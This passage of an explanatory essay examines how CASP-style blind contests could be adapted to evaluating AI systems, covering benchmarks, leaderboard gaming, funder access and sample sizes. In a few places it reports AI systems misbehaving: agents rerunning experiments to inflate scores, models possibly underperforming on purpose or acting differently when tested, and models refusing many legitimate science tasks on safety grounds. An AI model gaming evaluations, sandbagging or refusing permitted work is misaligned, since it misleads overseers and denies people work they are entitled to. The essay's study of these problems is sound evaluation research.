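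Before sharing any results, the researchers asked twelve collaborators to predict them. The median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but this did not happen. These predictions help readers judge whether the researchers merely found what their team expected.

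Using conference reviewers who do not know the author would remove the bias but introduce other problems. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, an earlier system, avoided this problem by disclosing all three papers they sent to a conference workshop in 2025, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold.

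Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and the models tested are no longer the newest. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models and more papers. The test's growth is limited by the number of researchers willing to share unpublished work and spend days grading the results.

### Proteins made for the test

In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general models could design new proteins that bind to chosen targets. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News, which summarised a report in *Nature*. If each design independently had an 11 per cent chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that did.

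Nobody can look up whether a newly designed protein binds its target, so, as in CACHE, the models could not have seen the laboratory results. The models may still have learned from known proteins that bind the same targets. Similarly, nearly all the promising compounds in CACHE's third round resembled known binders. The 11 per cent success rate is not comparable with CACHE's rates of 0.6 to 3.7 per cent, because CACHE tests small molecules from a catalogue against different targets.

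OpenAI's test had no outside organiser to give rival methods the same targets. Specialised biology programs helped supply the sequences and choose which designs to test, so the success rate reflects the general model and those programs together. A laboratory could measure what the general model adds by testing designs from the specialised programs alone in the same experiment.

### Forecasts that resolve later

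The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which AI models estimate the probability of future events. Its organisers draw questions automatically from prediction markets and from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics, and release a new set every two weeks. Because the events have not happened yet, no model can have trained on the answers. As in CAMEO, the weekly test of protein structure servers, the supply of questions does not depend on anyone keeping a secret.

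The organisers use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Companies have since released several generations of stronger models, so these figures are a poor guide to who leads now.

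The human forecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, whereas the models keep getting new ones, so the organisers have to adjust for differences in difficulty. A model can also get a good score on a question from a prediction market by repeating the current price, without forecasting anything. The market price is therefore a necessary baseline, just as the best template is in CASP.

### Coding agents on old CASP targets

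*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on targets from CASP16, held in 2024. The agents had to predict the positions of a protein's atoms within a fixed time by writing and running their own programs, without using other neural networks such as AlphaFold. They could search sequence and structure databases in only one of the test's two versions.

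The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases, roughly the level at which the overall fold is right. Without them, it averaged 24.1, not far above a random structure. With the databases, agents scored nearly as high as AlphaFold 3 on targets with close templates, but averaged less than half its score on targets for which the search found no template.

The agents could have encountered these targets in training, whereas CASP17's targets were new to its entrants. The CASP16 predictions and scores went online around the end of 2024, and laboratories have since released many of the structures. Epoch found signs that Fable 5.1 had trained on a paper from January 2026, so the training data of Fable 5.2, the next version and the model behind Zheng's best agent, almost certainly extend well past CASP16. Removing the databases during the test does not remove what the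 model learned earlier.

The agents' low score without databases suggests that they had not memorised the structures in a form they could use. The CASP16 targets were new to AlphaFold 3, whose training data end in 2021. Any leakage would therefore have favoured the agents, but they still did much worse than AlphaFold 3 on the targets without templates. That finding is more reliable than the agents' score of 56.9, which could be higher than they would achieve on new proteins.

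The agents' access to databases could also have exposed the answers, since a search of the current PDB could return the target's own structure. The search found no match for some targets, which suggests that Zheng's team excluded the targets' own entries, at least for those proteins.

Like many CASP groups, the agents also had trouble telling which of their own predictions was better. When an agent had made two attempts at the same protein, the better attempt got the better standard physics-based score only slightly more than half the time. An agent that entered CAMEO would face the same difficulty, but on structures it could not have seen.

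## Which parts of the design carry over to AI evaluation

CAMEO can test structure prediction servers every week because the PDB keeps supplying new answers. Few of the abilities that people want to measure in AI systems come with a supply like that. Borrowing CASP's design for AI therefore depends on four conditions:

- Someone can collect answers that are about to exist, or that exist but are not public.
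- Someone can tell whether a response is correct.
- The entrants want to do well.
- Somebody with no stake in the result can run the test.

Protein structure meets the first two unusually well. Chen explains that it suited this kind of test partly because the endpoint is fairly clear-cut, in that a predicted structure either matches the experimental one or does not.

### Five fields

| Field | Source of unseen answers | Way to score them |
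|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proofs that mathematicians have not published | Expert referees, or a computer for numbers and formal proofs |
| Software | Repairs and features that developers have not released | Hidden tests that run the program |
| Laboratory science | Unpublished measurements | Comparison with the measurement |
| Open-ended research | Unpublished papers | Expert opinion |
| Persuasion | A trial on people, run after the system is fixed | Difference between groups of participants |

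First Proof showed that mathematicians will hold back finished proofs for a test, but keeping the proofs away from AI companies is getting harder. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 per cent of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April. A mathematician who checks a draft with a chatbot may be giving the proof to the chatbot's owner, if the service keeps conversations. Epoch also has a collection that needs no secret answers. According to *About FrontierMath*, it consists of problems that have resisted serious attempts, and Epoch accepts a problem only if a computer can check a proposed solution. Using unsolved problems rules out leaked answers, but the computer check excludes problems whose solutions only a human reader could judge.

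Software is easier to score because hidden tests can check a program without an expert, and any solution that passes counts. But many projects discuss their fixes in public before releasing them, which can reveal the answers, and realistic tasks are expensive to build. *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the work on one benchmark of office and programming tasks at 3,000 person-hours, or nearly $1 million in labour.

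Among AI evaluations, those in laboratory science come closest to CASP. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents descriptions of experiments and asked them to rank the candidates by the measured result, such as reaction yield. They built 100 tasks from recent papers and 16 from unpublished experiments they had run with partner laboratories. The measured values stayed in a separate grading program that the agents could not access. On the unpublished experiments, 12 of the 13 combinations of model and agent software did significantly better than chance.

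The researchers did not use any AI model's scores to choose the unpublished tasks, but they chose most of the public ones partly by how GPT-6 Astra had done in trial runs, which may distort that model's score. The agents' rankings agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), so agreement among AI systems would be a poor substitute for the experiment.

Open-ended research is hard to score because experts disagree. Anthropic asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Their initial preferences matched those of other researchers 53 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after the raters discussed their scores and Anthropic kept only the ones they were confident about. The remaining scores are more reliable, but they leave out proposals that the experts found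 hard to judge, and good judgement may matter most for those.

Some fields produce answers to open-ended questions on known dates. *Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities* compares AI models' ideas for 2026 Formula 1 cars with the innovations that teams revealed before the season. The teams had a strong incentive to keep their designs secret. But a good idea that no team used would look like a bad one, much as an untested prediction in CAFA can't be distinguished from a wrong one.

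For persuasion, no answer exists until someone runs a trial, so leakage is hardly a problem. The drawback, as in CACHE, is that the organisers have to measure every answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a checklist for such trials, including what to randomise and how to stop one group's treatment from affecting another. A trial's result is an average over particular people at a particular time, and it may not hold for others. Each system also needs its own participants, because someone whom one system has already persuaded is no longer a fresh subject for the next.

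### Questions that the model's owner can read

Testing a closed model through its owner's servers reveals the questions to the owner. This does little harm to a test that uses each question once and closes before anybody could work out the answer, but it can ruin a benchmark that organisers want to reuse.

One partial remedy is to hide only the answers. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) describes a physics benchmark whose organisers keep the answers to 70 problems on a grading server. The server accepts only complete sets of 70 answers, returns a single overall score, and allows each account ten submissions a day. Nobody can check answers one at a time, but an account could still make 300 attempts in a month.

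In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried to hide the questions as well. They used a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. The model's owner and the evaluator both check this fingerprint, then the owner sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions. The enclave runs the test, returns the overall results and shuts down, so neither side sees the other's material.

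In the pilot, the researchers tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. Trask and colleagues say the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break the secrecy. Here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model, so the evaluators were relying heavily on the chip makers.

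Another drawback of the method is that evaluators who see only overall results can't tell how a model got its answers. Epoch had to read the transcripts to discover that agents had rerun experiments to improve their scores. An enclave that blocks outgoing messages would also make it hard to test agents that need to search the web.

### Many variants, one published score

CASP publishes every group's results and restricts multiple entries. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a popular leaderboard with looser rules. Arena users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their contests. Singh and colleagues found Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants before launching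 Llama 4 in 2025. A company that does this can see the private ratings and publish only the best.

Part of the gain is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap. That random error is why picking the better copy inflates the rating. Margins of about 21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 equally good variants would typically be rated about 22 points too high.

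The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and put it at about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread among the simulated variants arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Arena is probably right that the effect of luck fades, because new votes amount to a fresh test. It also argues that helping companies find their best model is good, and choosing a variant that really is better does no harm.

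Collecting new votes does not remove the advantage a model gains from training on the kinds of questions Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena replied that the result may not hold for human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge.

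Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The researchers recommend that Arena publish every score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow companies to test multiple variants, but Arena now marks a rating as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. The organisers of a sealed test could avoid most of the dispute by making each company register its entry before the questions come out, as CASP does.

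### FrontierMath and its funder

A test can also be blind for some entrants but not others. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and could see the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's role.

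IFP cites FrontierMath, where the best score rose from 2 to 25 per cent within months, as an example of how popular tests drive progress. The 25 per cent was apparently OpenAI's own figure for o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes the dispute that followed. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

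Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it could have scored many versions of a model on the problems and kept the best one, which its competitors could not do. There is no public evidence that it did this. Epoch responded by preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* confirms that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark.

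A test's funders do not need access to its answers. First Proof's organisers accept donations from AI companies but withhold the answers from every entrant. Any AI test that copies CASP could refuse a company's money unless the company agrees not to see the answers, and could tell contributors who is paying before they hand over their work.

FrontierMath also shows that secret answers can be wrong. Expert mathematicians had vetted the problems, but in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of them and removed 12 others, together 42 per cent of the original 350. CASP has found errors in its reference structures too, but everyone can eventually inspect those, whereas outsiders cannot check a benchmark that stays private.

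### Two years between rounds

Structure prediction changed slowly enough for a test every two years, at least until 2018. AI companies now release new models every few months, so a CASP-style report could describe systems that nobody uses any more. One solution is to renew the questions more often, as CAMEO and ForecastBench do. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) introduced ArxivRollBench, in which models fill gaps in recent papers or predict what comes next. Its organisers can replace the questions regularly, and do, because a computer can write the questions and score the answers. First Proof relies on expert referees, so it could not run every week.

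Organisers can also fix the test before the models are released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) studies how researchers can get the result they want by trying different settings of a language model. On 25 March 2026, after a pilot on 14 models, the researchers registered their datasets, 11 settings, exclusion rules and measures. They then ran the same analysis on six models released later, treating the first, Grok 4.20, as the main test. None of the six was available at registration, so the researchers could not have adjusted the plan to suit them. But the datasets already existed, so this approach is better at preventing researchers from adjusting the scoring than at keeping the answers from the models.

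More frequent rounds also have fewer questions each. A test that collects 200 findings a year could release about 17 a month, which is too few to distinguish systems unless their performance differs greatly.

### Entrants with a reason to score low

CASP's rules all guard against scores that are too high. The organisers have never needed to worry that a group was hiding its program's ability, because groups enter to show what they can do.

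That assumption can fail when the test is for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a weapon. A high score might oblige the developer to delay a release or add expensive safeguards. The AI model might also have a reason to do badly, if it can tell that it is being tested and that the result will affect it. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, includes "testing against models that might actively try to deceive us".

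Blind testing does not show whether a system that failed was trying. A system that solves a problem whose answer it could not have seen has the ability, whatever anyone's motives were, but one that fails may be unable to solve the problem or may not have tried. A low score in CASP is useful because the entrant was trying. In a test for danger, someone has to establish separately that the system tried. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, calls current methods of assessing the risks of general AI systems immature and warns against treating a passed test as proof of safety.

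A few of CASP's practices still help. Outside assessors have less reason than the developer to accept a low score, and a rule that the tested and released models be the same stops a company from submitting a weaker version. Arena already requires companies to confirm in writing that any model they give its users early access to is identical to the one they will release.

A model can also score low without deceit. In Tu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine. As a result, only 28 tasks had scores from all 13 configurations, while 94 had scores from all of the other 11. Counting each refusal as a failure would be fair to a scientist choosing a tool, since a refusal is no help, but it would mislead someone assessing danger, who needs to know what the model could do if it did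 not refuse.

Another approach is to test people's predictions of the models. GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes this as a way to measure how well evaluators understand what a model will do in conditions they have not tried. In April 2026 the Stanford laboratory AIMS opened a contest of a similar kind. *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026) invites entrants to submit code that predicts AI models' answers to hidden questions after seeing a small sample of their answers. The entrants want to be right, even if the model is not trying to answer well. But if a model behaves differently whenever it is being tested, the hidden questions will not reveal that.

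### Proposals for a CASP of AI

IFP wants the US government to create an office, TELOS, to commission tests of AI in areas that companies neglect, and cites CASP as a model. The pilot would cost $50 million over 12 months, with $5 million for each of five tests and the rest for staff and workshops. Outside groups would build and run the tests. IFP's main example is a contest to predict whether drugs will succeed in late-stage clinical trials, using data from past trials. This contest would be retrospective, since many of the results are already public and AI models may have been trained on them. Using trials that are still under way would make the contest blind, and their results arrive at roughly known times.

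John Moult and the founders of several similar experiments have formed a consortium to share methods and run tests across the sciences. Conscience's *BEACON* says the consortium aims to be the "unbiased, trusted arbiter of rigour" for science, including for AI systems that simulate cells. Few people have more experience of running blind tests than its founders. However, the consortium offers its funders a seat on its governance committee, so an AI company that funded it could help govern a test of its own products.

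Another proposal would rotate the work of organising. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), from researchers who use AI to simulate atoms, suggests that the winner of each blind contest should organise the next one and not compete in it. The organiser would then be someone who knows the problem, but the strongest group would miss every second contest, just when others want to compare themselves with it. The researchers see blind contests as a supplement to ordinary benchmarks, which can run all the time. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues for a sealed exam for language models in general.

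Some proposals that invoke CASP would not keep its safeguards. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common Task Method* credits AlphaFold's success to clearly defined tasks, public datasets, agreed measures and a constantly updated leaderboard, but such a leaderboard encourages the repeated scoring that CASP avoids. The organisation also mentions a suggestion by the biologist Erika DeBenedictis to add new data on demand, which would help. The Virtual Cell Challenge, which the Arc Institute modelled partly on CASP, shows how to combine a live leaderboard with a final test on separate data. According to Chen, its organisers switched off genes in human cells and measured the effects, then released data on 150 genes for training, used 50 more for the leaderboard and kept another 100 for the final ranking.

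Critics worry that such contests narrow a field, and Renaissance Philanthropy itself lists dangers of chasing the top score, including less cooperation, exaggerated claims and less respect for work that does not raise the number. Andreoletti, Mangul and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Reproducibility, and Progress*, support blind tests but note that many benchmarks cannot keep answers out of large pre-trained models and that computing costs keep some researchers from taking part. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) attributes AlphaFold's success partly to the two decades CASP's community spent defining the problem. Organizers of a new test can copy CASP's rules in a year, but building a community that trusts the measures and keeps supplying answers would take much longer.

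### An invented annual round

Suppose a university group wants to know how well AI systems predict laboratory results. It asks 120 laboratories for two unpublished findings each and turns each finding into a question with four options, such as which of four catalysts gave the highest yield. The laboratories repeat their measurements, and the group drops any question where the best two options are too close to separate. The group also asks the laboratories whether they have discussed their results with an AI service that keeps conversations. It does not drop a question just because current AI systems answer it correctly.

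Each developer registers one system by 1 May. The organisers encrypt the answers and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, so that anyone can later check that it hasn't changed. On 1 June they send all the questions to all the systems, with no human help allowed, and record the responses. The developers can then read the questions, but the round closes after 72 hours, too soon for them to repeat most of the experiments. The laboratories publish nothing until the round closes.

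Two outside scientists in each field judge the results. They have no ties to any developer, know the groups only by number, and announce the main measure in April. They may add other measures later, as CASP's assessors do. A refusal counts as a wrong answer in the main ranking, and the assessors also report how often each system refused.

Random guessing would get 25 per cent right, which is too weak a baseline. The organisers also compare results with a simple rule, such as choosing the option most like the best one in published work, and with a group of scientists who answer the same questions. They add an open-weight AI model because they can keep it unchanged and use it again next year, whereas a company could withdraw a closed model.

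The number of questions decides what the round can show. Suppose one system would get 40 per cent right in the long run and another 55 per cent. If the two systems answer different questions, the number each one needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.40)²

which comes to 170. The 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (the test's power). The terms in the second bracket measure how much luck affects each system's score.

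A round needs fewer questions if both systems answer the same ones and tend to get the same ones wrong. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, both systems get 34 right, only the stronger one gets another 21, and only the weaker one gets another 6. Only the 27 questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which is stronger, and the round needs about 90 questions. With 50, it would miss the difference almost half the time. If the systems' successes were unrelated, using the same questions would not reduce the number needed, which would be about 170 again.

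For the same reason, the organisers keep an old model and run it on the new questions alongside this year's winner. Comparing the winner with last year's score would take about 170 questions in each year and assume that both sets were equally hard. Running both models on the same questions avoids that assumption and usually takes fewer questions.

More findings are also needed if those from one laboratory are similar, so that a system does well or badly on all of them. If the difference in performance between two systems has a correlation of 0.1 among findings from the same laboratory, using five findings per laboratory would raise the total required from about 90 to about 130, and using two would raise it to about 100. Tu and colleagues' 16 unpublished tasks came from only four series of experiments, so they provide less information than 16 unrelated tasks would.

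Comparing many systems also makes a false result more likely. With 20 entrants there are 190 possible pairs, and a simple correction for that many comparisons raises the number of questions needed from about 90 to about 240. If the organisers announce in advance that they will compare each entrant only with the old model, there are 20 comparisons and about 175 questions are enough, or a little over 190 if each laboratory supplies two findings. The 240 findings in this invented round would allow for losing about a fifth to leaks, failed repeats and close results.
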